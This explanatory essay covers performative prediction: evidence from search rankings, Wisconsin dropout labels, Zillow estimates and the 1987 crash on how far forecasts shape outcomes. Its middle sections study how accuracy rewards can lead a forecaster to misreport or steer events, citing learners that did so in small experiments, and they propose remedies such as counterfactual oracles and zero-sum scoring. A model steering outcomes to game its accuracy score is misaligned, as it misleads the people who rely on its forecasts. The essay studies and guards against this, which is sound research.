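Varying the models means some people have to use a worse one, but that may be worth it when the harm comes from everyone's combined actions. Suppose many shops all use the best model, which has an error variance of 1. Their errors are identical, so their average error also has a variance of 1. If they instead use different models, each with an error variance of 1.3 and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the variance of the average falls to about 0.65. Their supplier is better off, although every shop has a worse forecast.

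When the harm falls on individuals separately, the objection is much stronger. A patient gains nothing from a worse diagnosis because other hospitals make different mistakes. Variety would help that patient only if they sought a second opinion, since a second hospital using the same model would repeat the first one's error. When the harm comes from many decisions combined, varying the limits or the timing usually sacrifices less than varying the models, because everyone can keep the best forecast.

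A deeper objection is that people should agree when the information is true. If a company is about to fail, its share price should drop, and traders who disagree only delay this. Hall accepts that his imagined algorithm would make prices more accurate in normal times. A regulator who penalised similar forecasts would therefore punish accuracy. Suppose the true value has a variance of 9, and two forecasters make independent errors, each with a variance of 1. Their forecasts have a correlation of 0.9, although their errors are uncorrelated. The floor derived earlier depends on the correlation between errors, which regulators can measure only after the outcome is known.

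Economists have debated whether accurate public information can do harm. In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris and Shin (2002) studied people who want to be right but also want to match what others do. Such people rely too heavily on a public announcement because they know everyone else has heard it, so any error in it affects them all. A more accurate announcement can leave them worse off if it leads them to neglect better private information. Svensson (2006) replied in *Social Value of Public Information: Comment* that this requires private information to be more than eight times as precise as the announcement, which he thought unlikely for a central bank. His reply is convincing for announcements of facts, but it does not cover the case of the 400 shops, where the information was true but the supplier had only 100 cases.

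During a sudden fall, nobody can be sure how much of it reflects true news and how much comes from forced sales, but an exchange can halt trading briefly without knowing. If the news is true, the halt delays the price's move to its new level by a few minutes, which hurts anyone who urgently needs to sell. If forced sales are driving the fall, the halt gives buyers a chance to return.

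## How large the influence of a forecast is when measured

Trading halts delay urgent sales, giving users different models leaves some with a worse one, and randomised trials cost money. These measures are worthwhile only if forecasts change outcomes enough to matter, and there is a good case that most forecasts do not.

### The sceptic's case

Most forecasts reach few people. A shop's private demand forecast changes only that shop's orders, and a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. Fybish and Susnjak note that feedback loops are common in product recommendation and medical diagnosis but less common in fields such as weather prediction.

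Even when people do react, the effect may be small beside ordinary noise. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues worked out what a developer loses by ignoring it. Suppose each extra unit in the forecast raises the outcome by α. The training data then include α times the old model's forecasts, while the outcomes after an update include α times the new model's forecasts. A developer who overlooks this is wrong by α times the difference between the two. With squared error, the average loss is

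extra error = α²d²

where d² is the average squared difference between the old and new forecasts.

Suppose a shop's sales forecasts typically miss by 10 units because customers are unpredictable, and a new model's forecasts differ from the old one's by 10 units. If α, the strength of the influence, is 0.1, ignoring the influence adds 1 to a squared error of 100, and the typical miss grows from 10 to 10.05, which is too little to notice. If α is 0.8, the typical miss grows to 12.8. The added squared error is proportional to the square of α, so ignoring a weak influence does very little damage.

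When sensitivity is low, retraining settles close to the best available model, so it deals with much of the remaining problem. A sceptic can reasonably conclude that the developer should spend the rest of the budget on better data.

This argument is sound if α is small, but someone has to measure α to find out. Ordinary records may not reveal it, for the reasons given in the section on forecasting the result of each action.

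### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how far a firm can move the people who use its system. Let z(u) be the data for person u as things stand, and z_f(u) the data for the same person if the firm took action f, such as deploying a different model. Performative power is

P = the maximum, over all actions f, of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

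Here "dist" is whatever distance suits the question, such as the difference in hours spent watching a type of video. The investigator also chooses which people and actions to count, so a firm has no single level of power. A video platform may have a lot of power over what viewers watch and little over what they buy.

Because P is a maximum, testing any one action gives a lower bound on it. P also uses distances, so changes in opposite directions do not cancel out. If a platform's new ranking makes half of viewers watch an hour more and the other half an hour less, everyone's viewing time changes by an hour, but an experiment that compares only averages would find no effect.

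An investigator can estimate the effect of an action by running a randomised trial or by comparing similar cases that the system treats differently, as with banded credit scores. A recommendation system, for example, must put one item in the top slot and another in the second, even if it rates them almost equally. If the top item gets far more clicks, the difference is mostly due to position.

Performative power, P, also limits how much modelling people's reactions can gain over ordinary training, which makes the sceptic's case precise. As before, let L be the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. Deploying a model then changes its expected loss by at most LP from its value on current data. At worst, deployment can raise the loss of the model that fits current data best by LP and lower a rival's by LP, so the rival's final advantage is at most 2LP. If P is close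 to zero, modelling reactions cannot gain much.

Competition can reduce P. In a theoretical model, Hardt and colleagues found that a monopoly can have a lot of power over its customers, whereas two firms with interchangeable services may have none, because customers can leave. But firms that each have a low P can still have a large influence together, as the 1,000 farmers in the first section did. A company that supplies all the farmers with one forecasting method has an influence that no single farmer has.

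### Moving a search result down one place

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. Google had moved rival services down the page and put its own in eye-catching boxes. The effect of this depended on how many clicks a website loses when it moves down.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this influence without access to Google's systems. They built a browser extension that hid each results page for about 40 milliseconds. In that time it randomly left the page unchanged, swapped two of the top three results, hid the advertisements and shopping boxes, or made both changes. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms.

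The 85 participants used it for their everyday searches between September 2023 and January 2024. They made 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after the researchers removed unreliable records and each person's first four days of data.

On Google, the top result normally received 43 per cent of clicks. When it swapped places with the second result, it received 24 per cent, a loss of 44 per cent of its clicks. When it moved down two places, its share fell by 27 percentage points, more than half of its clicks. For searches that normally showed a shopping box, the researchers estimated that adding advertisements and boxes and moving the top result down one place would together reduce that result's clicks by 66 per cent.

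These effects are large for such a small change, and the random assignment leaves little doubt that the change caused them. Their exact size is less certain for the general public, because the researchers recruited people they could contact personally. But the Commission had reported a similar loss in Britain for a two-place move, which suggests that the Google result is not peculiar to this group. Only about 600 searches used Bing, too few for a firm estimate.

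Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. A search engine that learned only from clicks could therefore treat almost any of these rankings as correct, much like the lender whose records kept confirming its forecast. But Google's own first choice got more clicks in the top position than the other results did when the extension moved them there. Clicks depended on both a result's quality and its position, and only the experiment could separate the two effects.

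### A dropout warning with an uncertain effect

A prediction can be informative without having much measurable influence. From 2012 to 2023, the US state of Wisconsin ran a system that predicted which middle-school students would fail to graduate from high school on time. It used over 40 facts about each student and labelled the student's risk low, moderate or high. Schools were supposed to help the students labelled high risk, which was meant to make those predictions self-defeating.

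Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, checked the predictions against the outcomes of about 215,000 students. Nearly 97 per cent of students labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent at moderate risk and under 70 per cent at high risk. The labels sorted students well, but these graduation rates do not show whether the labels helped any of them.

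To measure the effect of the system's risk labels, the researchers compared students just above and just below its cut-offs, a method called regression discontinuity design. The system predicted each student's chance of graduating, added a small margin of error, and gave a high-risk label if the total was below 0.785. A jump in graduation rates at that line would be an effect of the label.

| Change of label | Students near the line | Effect on graduation | 95% interval |
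|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

An increase of 4.8 points would be valuable, since it is about the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also consistent with no effect. Although the study covered a whole state for years, fewer than 2,000 students were close enough to the high-risk line to count. By a rough calculation, reliably detecting an effect of this size would take about four times as many. The result is weak evidence for the sceptic because it does not rule out an important effect.

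Like any comparison at a cut-off, this one covers only students near the cut-off, and the researchers included only districts that used the system. It cannot show what would have happened to Wisconsin's students if the system had not existed.

However, there are good reasons to expect a small effect. Schools chose whether to log on, and about two-thirds of districts did so regularly. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what schools did in response. Nobody can therefore tell whether the help failed or students labeled high-risk rarely got any.

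Any effect of a label on a student would also have taken years to influence later predictions, because the state had to wait for students to reach graduation age before using their data to train the model. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was trained on students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16.

### House prices and shared information

Zillow, an American property website, publishes estimates, called Zestimates, of the market value of about 104 million homes. Homes with high Zestimates sell for more, but this doesn't show that the estimates influence prices, because the algorithm uses much of the same information as sellers and buyers. A house with a large garden would get a high estimate and sell for a high price even if nobody looked at Zillow.

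Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, used three updates to Zillow's algorithm in 2019 to separate the two explanations. Suppose an update gives more weight to a second bathroom. The estimates for two-bathroom homes rise at once, although the homes have not changed. If their sellers then ask for more, relative to sellers of other homes, the estimate is the likely cause. The method assumes that people did not start to value a second bathroom more at the same time for other reasons.

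In a study of homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh, a 1 per cent higher estimate before a home went on sale raised the seller's asking price by 0.73 per cent. The figure was 0.58 per cent for homes listed within about a month of an update, where the study's assumption is safest. A 1 per cent higher estimate after listing raised the final sale price by 0.08 per cent for a given asking price.

For a $500,000 home, an estimate that is $10,000 too high would raise the asking price by about $7,300. With the asking price held fixed, the same error in the later estimate would raise the sale price by about $800. The sale-price result is less secure because it comes from only 1,059 sales and becomes smaller and less certain without the June update. It also leaves out any effect the estimate has on the sale price through the asking price.

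Zillow's algorithm uses asking and sale prices to update its estimates. In March 2022 Zillow reported a median error of 1.9 per cent for homes on the market and 6.9 per cent for other homes. Some of that difference reflects what sellers know about their own homes, but some may be circular, because the algorithm uses asking prices that its earlier estimates helped to set.

Fu and colleagues simulated what this loop would do to a large error. They raised the estimates of 10,000 similar homes by an average of 20 per cent. Asking and sale prices jumped, then returned to normal after about 60 weeks. Each step passed on only part of the error, so the error shrank, as in the first section when the response function had a slope between −1 and 1. Errors in the estimates of individual homes had even less effect, since the algorithm averages over many comparable homes. If buyers pay more because asking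 prices are higher, a real error could last longer than it did in the simulation.

The researchers also looked for lasting errors in real sales. When the United States declared a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020, sale prices were unexpectedly high compared with asking prices in some postal areas and unexpectedly low in others. The gap between these areas closed within a few months, whereas it should have persisted or grown if the loop preserved such disturbances.

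Zillow's estimates thus strongly influence sellers but do not seem to distort the market, and may even improve it. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* found that the estimates benefit both buyers and sellers on average, because a seller who is less uncertain about a home's value can wait for a buyer who really wants it. Poorer neighbourhoods gained more because people there had been less certain about prices.

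### Why Zillow's losses do not prove feedback

Zillow also ran a business that bought, renovated and resold homes. It closed this business in November 2021 after losing about $304 million in one quarter. It had bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021), and it expected to resell homes for less than it had paid.

This may have been a feedback loop in which Zillow's purchases pushed up local prices, which raised its estimates and led it to pay still more, but several other explanations fit the same facts. Zillow's chief executive blamed the unpredictability of house prices, which were moving very fast during the pandemic. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) reported that Zillow had already paused its purchases because of a backlog of renovations.

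The business also had a weakness that did not depend on feedback. *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) had studied companies of this kind before the closure. They must make offers quickly to attract sellers, so they miss faults that an algorithm cannot easily detect. Owners know about these faults and are most eager to accept when the offer is too high. A company can therefore overpay on average for the homes it buys, even if its estimates are right on average across all homes.

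To test for feedback, researchers would have to compare home prices in areas where Zillow bought many homes with prices in similar areas where it bought few. The size of Zillow's loss can't show whether feedback occurred, because an ordinary forecasting error could have cost as much.

### A formula that traders made true for a time

The best-known historical case concerns options, which are rights to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a fixed "strike price" by a certain date. The Black-Scholes formula of 1973 calculates what an option should cost from the share's price and volatility (how much the price swings), the strike price, the time left and the interest rate.

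The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo studied how traders used the formula on the Chicago options exchange, which opened in the same year. At first, market prices often differed considerably from the formula's prices. Traders then began to carry printed sheets of the formula's prices, buying options that traded below them and selling those that traded above them. Market prices moved towards the formula's. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) call this the canonical demonstration of a model that "made itself true" in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*.

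One way to check the formula's fit is to use it to calculate the volatility implied by each option's market price. If the formula fits, options on the same asset with the same end date should give the same volatility, whatever their strike price. Before October 1987 they roughly did. After that month's crash, options that protect against a steep fall in share prices stayed more expensive than the formula implied.

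After 1987, traders kept using the formula but entered a different volatility for each strike price. A model can keep its influence after its predictions stop coming true, which fits MacKenzie's distinction between "effective" performativity, where using a model changes something in the world, and "Barnesian" performativity, where using it makes the world more like the model.

This history gives no reliable estimate of the formula's influence. There was no similar exchange where traders lacked the formula, and trading became cheaper and more competitive in the same years, which could also have brought prices closer to the formula's. The close fit ended after the 1987 crash, which suggests that it was not a permanent feature of option prices, but fear of another crash might have ended it whatever formula traders had used.

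### What makes an influence large

Newer work has not filled this gap. Fu and colleagues say causal evidence for every step of a feedback loop is scarce, and the reviews and frameworks of 2025 and 2026 mostly classify performative effects. For example, Fybish and Susnjak propose rating a model on how strongly it influences outcomes and how much harm that could do. The second rating matters because even a weak influence deserves attention if it occasionally leads doctors to withdraw life support. Still, the existing measurements give some idea of where to expect a strong influence.

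A forecast's total influence depends on how many people it reaches as well as how much it affects each of them. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues illustrate this with a price-comparison site that gets 80 per cent of its visitors from Google, and 70 per cent of those arrive while the site ranks in the top two results. If rearranging the page removes 53 per cent of those top-two clicks, the site loses about 30 per cent of all its visitors. If only 10 per cent of its visitors came from Google, it would lose less than 4 per cent. A forecasting product reaches every customer who uses it, so the supplier should measure its influence across all of them.

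Influence is also greater when action follows automatically. A search engine's prediction of relevance takes effect as soon as the page appears. In Wisconsin, a counsellor had to log on, notice the label, decide to act and have help to offer. If help raised a student's chance of graduating by 10 percentage points but only 40% of labels led to help, labels would raise that chance by 4 points on average. Software that places orders or trades without asking anyone removes these steps, so measurements made when people could ignore the forecast may understate its effect when software acts on it.

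Finally, a forecast can have a large effect only if people are free to respond to it. Sellers can ask any price, and their asking prices followed Zillow's estimates closely. A sale also needs a buyer, who can inspect the house and compare it with others, and the estimate had much less effect on the sale price for a given asking price. Someone choosing between two similar search results loses nothing by switching. Wisconsin's schools were far less able to respond, since dropping out depended heavily on conditions that a label could not change. Five schools accounted for 10 per cent of the state's dropouts.

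## Whether rewarding accuracy makes a forecaster steer events

When people respond freely to a forecast, the forecaster can change the event as well as predict it. The school that minimized its error by telling every student to expect failure was only pursuing accuracy. Developers also train most forecasting models for accuracy, so it matters whether this training alone would lead a model to steer events.

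### Why honesty normally pays

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score that depends on the forecast and on what happens. The rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Squared error is strictly proper. As in the exam example, the expected error of a forecast f for an event with probability p is the event's uncertainty, p(1 − p), plus the squared miss, (p − f)². A forecaster who can't affect p can reduce only the miss, by reporting p.

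This argument requires p to stay the same whatever the forecast is. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that the computer scientist John McCarthy stated this condition in 1956, when he assumed that the forecaster could not influence the event. If the forecast can change p, the forecaster can also score better by making the event more predictable, as the school did.

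### How far the best-scoring forecast can be from the truth

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, people can react to forecasts in ways that leave exactly one correct forecast but let a false one score better. This can happen even when people react weakly enough that repeatedly updating and republishing the forecast would make it settle. Across a broad class of smooth random reactions, a correct forecast strictly between 0 and 100 per cent almost never scores best.

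A forecaster scored on squared error can lower its expected error by misreporting slightly. Suppose an event has probability 0.3 + 0.1f, where f is the announced forecast, so that the correct forecast is 33.3 per cent. Announcing slightly less adds almost nothing to the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability, but it lowers the event's uncertainty by more. Expected error is lowest when the forecaster announces 31.25 per cent, which makes the true probability 33.1 per cent.

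Oesterheld and colleagues proved a bound which implies that, for yes-or-no events scored by squared error, the best-scoring forecast is off by at most the slope of the response function times the forecast's distance from 50 per cent. The forecast is off by at most 5 percentage points when the slope is 0.1, but can be off by as much as 25 when the slope is 0.5. Weak influence therefore limits the inaccuracy, as it does for retraining.

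A forecast can be nearly accurate and still do harm. In the paper's example of a bank run, a newspaper's forecast would match the actual chance of a run if it published 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Under squared error, the paper's formula gives the best score to a forecast that a run is certain, and publishing that forecast makes the actual chance 94.6 per cent. The forecast is only 5.4 percentage points off, but publishing 10 per cent would have been exactly accurate and made a run much less likely.

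The paper's simulations give some idea of typical errors when there are more than two outcomes. They used 948 randomly generated reactions to forecasts about five outcomes. On average, the best-scoring forecast's error was equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. Real audiences may react much less than these simulated ones.

A different scoring rule can make the error for yes-or-no events arbitrarily small, but such rules penalise the same small misreport far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. By a rough calculation for a slope of 0.5, keeping the error below 5 percentage points requires a penalty about five times as large near 67 per cent as near 50, and keeping it below 1 point requires one about 4,000 times as large. A model trained this way might learn very little about events near 50 per cent. For three or more outcomes,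 Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, built a simple class of rules that removes the reward for manipulation, but only for a model of yes-or-no forecasts.

### Why the training method matters

These theorems identify the forecast that would score best. Whether a trained model gives that forecast depends on how its developers train it.

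In ordinary retraining, the algorithm compares possible forecasts against outcomes that have already happened, so it can reduce its error only by changing the forecast, not the outcomes. If retraining settles, it settles on a correct forecast, and when several forecasts would be correct, it does not favour the more predictable one. In the bank-run example, retraining ends at 10 per cent if it starts below 60 and at 90 if it starts above. A high starting forecast can therefore lead to a run, but the training does not reward causing one.

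If a company releases several versions of a model to separate groups of users and keeps the most accurate one, it can end up keeping a version that happened to make its users more predictable, even though nobody designed it to. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists other ways a model could come to steer events. The model might itself search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Competition between firms might favour models that steer events. A model trained only on historical data might also keep aiming to score well when it is used in a setting where its forecasts have influence.

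*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed in small experiments that the training method can determine whether a forecaster steers events. In one test, a learner repeatedly predicted two numbers that varied randomly around zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removed all the variation from the other at the next step. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its current error, kept predicting zero for both.

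The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often gave a worse prediction of one number to make the other easier to predict. The measure of error was the same with and without population-based training.

Agents sometimes acted in ways that raised future rewards even when researchers set them to maximise only the current one. In another test, cooperating reduced an agent's current reward by half a point but raised its next reward by a full point, so these agents should never have cooperated. Yet agents using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five, without any population-based training. Because these agents mostly repeated their last action,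 they cooperated mainly when they had just cooperated and rewards were high. They therefore estimated cooperating to be about as valuable as not cooperating.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that recommends articles. Population-based training made the service's predictions accurate sooner, and made both the mix of readers and their interests change faster. Among recommenders more than 60 per cent accurate, those trained this way caused more change than others of equal accuracy. The researchers had written readers' reactions into the simulation, so the results are weak evidence of how far real readers would shift.

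One proposed remedy is to move each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any benefit from steering goes to the next learner. This nearly eliminated steering in the two small tests but did not work in the news simulation.

### Evidence from current systems

Recent experiments on language models are relevant to this question but do not test steering. *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* (2026) reports that models rating the sentiment of companies' earnings calls changed their ratings when told what the ratings would later be used for. The models were not retrained, so a current model can adapt its output to a purpose stated in its instructions. But the ratings could not influence the economic results they were compared with.

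*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) tested whether language models forecast better when they have a stake in the result. The models predicted whether other models would answer questions correctly, with or without a fictional betting market. Accuracy was 81.5 per cent with betting and 79.1 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance. A promised reward may therefore have little effect on a model that is already trained, and a scoring rule probably matters more during training.

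Studies of deployed forecasting systems have mainly measured their influence on people. The search experiment showed that a ranking changes clicks, and the Zillow study showed that estimates change asking prices. Neither study tested whether the system had learned to choose outputs because they made people more predictable. An operator could test for this by comparing a model chosen for its accuracy after release with one fitted only to past data. If the first model does better after release but worse on data from users whom neither model has influenced, steering is a likely explanation.

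Most scoring rules thus provably create an incentive to steer events, and small learners have acted on it under some training methods. That is enough reason to remove the incentive where a forecast strongly influences the outcome, and researchers have proposed several ways to do so.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a "counterfactual oracle". An oracle here is an AI system that does nothing except answer questions. The design works as follows:

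1. The oracle answers a question whose outcome can be checked later, such as how much profit a company will make.
2. A random draw, with a small chance of success, determines whether to erase the answer.
3. If the draw erases it, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic checker waits for the outcome and applies a proper scoring rule.
4. Otherwise people read the answer, and the oracle gets zero whatever happens next.

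Scoring a forecaster only on answers that nobody reads restores its incentive to be honest, because an unread answer can't affect the outcome. The best-scoring answer is then an accurate forecast of what would happen if nobody read it.

A forecast of what will happen if nobody reads it may be wrong once people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company made 70 per cent of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 when people read a forecast of 6. The correct public forecast would have been 10.5. The network's error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed too low.

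When a forecast is wrong because it ignores its own effect, that is often the right kind of error for a warning. Officials in Los Angeles needed to know how bad the traffic would be if nobody changed their plans. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about forecasts of risk, which people hope to prove wrong. Such a forecast is less useful to an investor who wants to know what next month's price will be after everyone has seen the forecast.

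The design depends on erased answers having no influence. It fails if someone leaks them, or if the oracle can influence the checker. It can also fail if people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first may then forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer. Questions about actions are also difficult, because a hospital that wants to learn whether a treatment works would have to give the treatment even when it can't see the forecast.

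Learning only from erased answers is also slow, and each erasure leaves people without advice. If the draw erases one answer in 100, 10,000 questions provide only 100 scores to learn from. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the system's model of the world. This avoids both problems, but the answers are then only as good as that model.

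### Choosing at random so that every forecast counts

A counterfactual oracle in effect forecasts what would happen if people ignored its forecast. Decision-makers usually want a conditional forecast for each action they might take. These forecasts stay correct whichever action people choose, but they give the forecaster a new way to steer events.

Boeken and colleagues give the example of a road, Route A, where traffic jams are hard to predict. A forecaster can falsely predict a terrible jam there, so that everyone takes the more predictable Route B. The forecast for Route B is correct and scores well, and nobody finds out that the forecast for Route A was false.

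Paying experts to improve on earlier forecasts doesn't solve the problem. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The current forecasts are 67 per cent for solar and 40 per cent for wind. An expert knows that the true figure for solar is 33 per cent. If the expert says so, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast was already right. If the expert also claims that wind is certain to lose money, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the expert earns a reward for correcting the solar forecast.

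Chen and colleagues proved that, in a market with several experts, honesty is always an expert's best strategy only if every action has some chance of being taken. If the company will never choose solar, an expert's report about solar can't change the expert's expected score. The company can fix this by choosing at random and dividing the score by the probability of the action it takes. Suppose it chooses wind 95 per cent of the time and solar 5 per cent. When it chooses solar, it multiplies the score by 20. On average, each forecast then counts as much as if the company had tested both actions, so the expert gains nothing by influencing the choice.

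If the shop that skipped some of its extra orders at random adjusted its scores this way, the same trial would also remove the reward for steering the buyer.

This remedy works only if the decision-maker sometimes takes the worse actions, and if the probability of each action is known. Few doctors would agree to give a treatment they believe is harmful, even to one patient in 1,000. Rare actions also make the scores erratic. An action with a 1 in 1,000 chance multiplies the score by 1,000 when it happens, and a model needs an enormous amount of data to learn from such scores.

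Boeken and colleagues offer an alternative that leaves the choice of action alone. They score only the squared miss, (p − f)², and drop the term for uncertainty, so making events predictable earns nothing. Nobody can see p directly, but the decision-maker can estimate it from several cases with the same forecast and action. Among n cases, let p̂ be the share in which the event happened. The estimate of the squared miss is

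(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

The subtraction removes the part of the gap due to chance. Under this rule, the school whose students pass with probability 0.2 + 0.5f would do best by announcing 0.4, the correct forecast. But the rule needs at least two comparable cases, so it can't score a forecast of a single election. It also treats all correct forecasts alike, so in the bank-run example it gives no reason to choose 10 per cent over 90. And it doesn't reward accurate forecasts about actions that nobody takes.

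Another option is to reward the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a small enough reward for accuracy then leads the forecaster to report both the best action and a correct forecast of its result. This requires a decision-maker who can put a value on every outcome and knows that the best action is better than the others by at least some minimum amount.

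### Making forecasters compete

In Hudson's method, two or more forecasters make conditional forecasts, and each receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. These final scores always add up to zero. Steering people towards a more predictable action improves everyone's accuracy, so the gain cancels out. The method doesn't require random choices or a value for every outcome.

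Suppose action A succeeds 50 per cent of the time and action B 25 per cent. A single forecaster scored by squared error does better by claiming that A succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, because the decision-maker then chooses B and the expected error falls from 0.25 to about 0.19. With two forecasters, the decision-maker believes the more favourable forecast for each action. If one forecaster understates A and the other is honest, the decision-maker still chooses A, and the dishonest forecaster loses to the honest one by 0.09 in expected error. If both understate A, either can beat the other by 0.09 by switching to the truth. Overstating B also fails, because the honest forecaster scores better when B succeeds less often than the other forecast.

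Hudson proved that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can guarantee both the best choice and an honest forecast of its result. Developers are therefore unlikely to get this guarantee by accident.

In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained models to account for their effect on the decision. Under ordinary scoring, the models became very accurate about the chosen actions but less accurate about actions in general, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Under zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and results kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced steering in models that had already learned it. Hudson notes that the method still needs testing in more complex settings and on real data.

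The proof assumes that the forecasters all have the same information. Suppose two forecasters know that action A succeeds half the time, but only one knows that action B succeeds 40 per cent of the time. The other believes B succeeds 10 per cent of the time. If both report honestly, the decision-maker chooses A and neither forecaster outscores the other. But the better-informed forecaster can claim 51 per cent for B, which leads the decision-maker to choose B, the worse action. That forecaster then wins, because its forecast is off by 11 points and its rival's is off by 30.

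Using two copies of one model makes their information more alike. But if both copies make the same mistake, both score zero, and comparing them can't reveal the error.

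## Whether shared models deepened past market crashes

When many traders make the same mistake, they hurt others as well as themselves, because their trades move prices for everyone. Regulators who worry about AI traders often point to earlier crashes in which traders followed similar formulas. Those formulas were much simpler than today's AI, but unusually detailed trading records from some of the crashes give some idea of how much the formulas contributed.

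### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

In the 1980s many American pension funds adopted portfolio insurance, a strategy meant to let them gain from rising share prices while limiting their losses. Instead of buying put options, which give the right to sell at a fixed price, the funds imitated them by using a formula to sell shares as the market fell and buy them back as it rose.

Suppose a fund has £100 million and wants never to fall below £80 million. Under a simplified version of the rule, it holds shares worth three times the amount it has above £80 million and keeps the rest in cash.

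| Market | Fund's value (£m) | Shares the rule allows (£m) | Shares to sell (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100.0 | 60.0 | none |
| After a 10% fall | 94.0 | 42.0 | 12.0 |
| After a second 10% fall | 89.8 | 29.4 | 8.4 |
| After a third 10% fall | 86.9 | 20.6 | 5.9 |

The fund stays above £80 million as long as it can sell after each fall and before the next. If prices drop by more than a third before it can sell anything, it falls below the limit. The formula therefore relied on there always being buyers at close to the last price.

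It also assumed that prices would not swing too much, because selling low and buying back higher costs money. If the market falls by 10 per cent and then returns to its starting point, the fund is left with £98.7 million. After a 20 per cent fall and recovery, it is left with £94 million. stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, an account by someone who worked on the official inquiry, explains that these losses were supposed to be smaller than the price of a real put option. They would be only if the market swung less than option prices implied.

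Both assumptions were reasonable for one fund acting alone. But the inquiry, by the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) under Nicholas Brady, found that by October 1987 funds were insuring $60 billion to $90 billion of shares in this way, an amount that had more than quadrupled that year. It also found that the strategy had helped to push prices up beforehand, because pension funds bought more shares than they otherwise would have, expecting to be able to get out quickly.

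The fall began with bad news on Wednesday 14 October, when the government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than markets had expected and members of Congress proposed ending tax benefits for company takeovers. By Friday evening the market was down about 10 per cent. A typical insurance formula called for selling more than 20 per cent of a portfolio after such a fall, so the insured funds should have sold at least $12 billion of shares, but they had sold less than $4 billion. One adviser told a client over the weekend to sell 70 per cent of its remaining shares on Monday.

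Other traders could work out that the insurers still had a lot to sell. Some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices. On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 per cent.

The insurers sold mostly index futures, contracts that track the whole market and are quicker and cheaper to trade than hundreds of separate shares. The last column gives their share of the futures sales the task force could trace, excluding sales by exchange-floor traders for their own accounts.

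| Day | Futures sold by portfolio insurers | Share of traced sales |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 October | $0.5 billion | 14% |
| Thursday 15 October | $1.0 billion | 19% |
| Friday 16 October | $2.1 billion | 26% |
| Monday 19 October | $4.0 billion | 43% |
| Tuesday 20 October | $2.8 billion | 38% |

On Monday the insurers also sold about $1.7 billion of shares on the New York Stock Exchange, roughly 8 per cent of all sales there. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling pressure from the futures market to the stock market.

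The task force blamed an "illusion of liquidity". On an ordinary day each fund could find enough buyers for its sales, which encouraged funds to adopt a strategy that needed far more buyers than existed. Even on Monday the insurers sold only a small fraction of what their formulas required.

These figures show that portfolio insurers sold a great deal, but not how much of the fall they caused. Only 3 per cent of American shares changed hands during the crash, yet the total value of all American shares dropped by about $1 trillion, so the amount a group traded is a poor guide to its effect on prices. To measure that effect, an economist would need to know how far prices would have fallen if the insurers had not traded.

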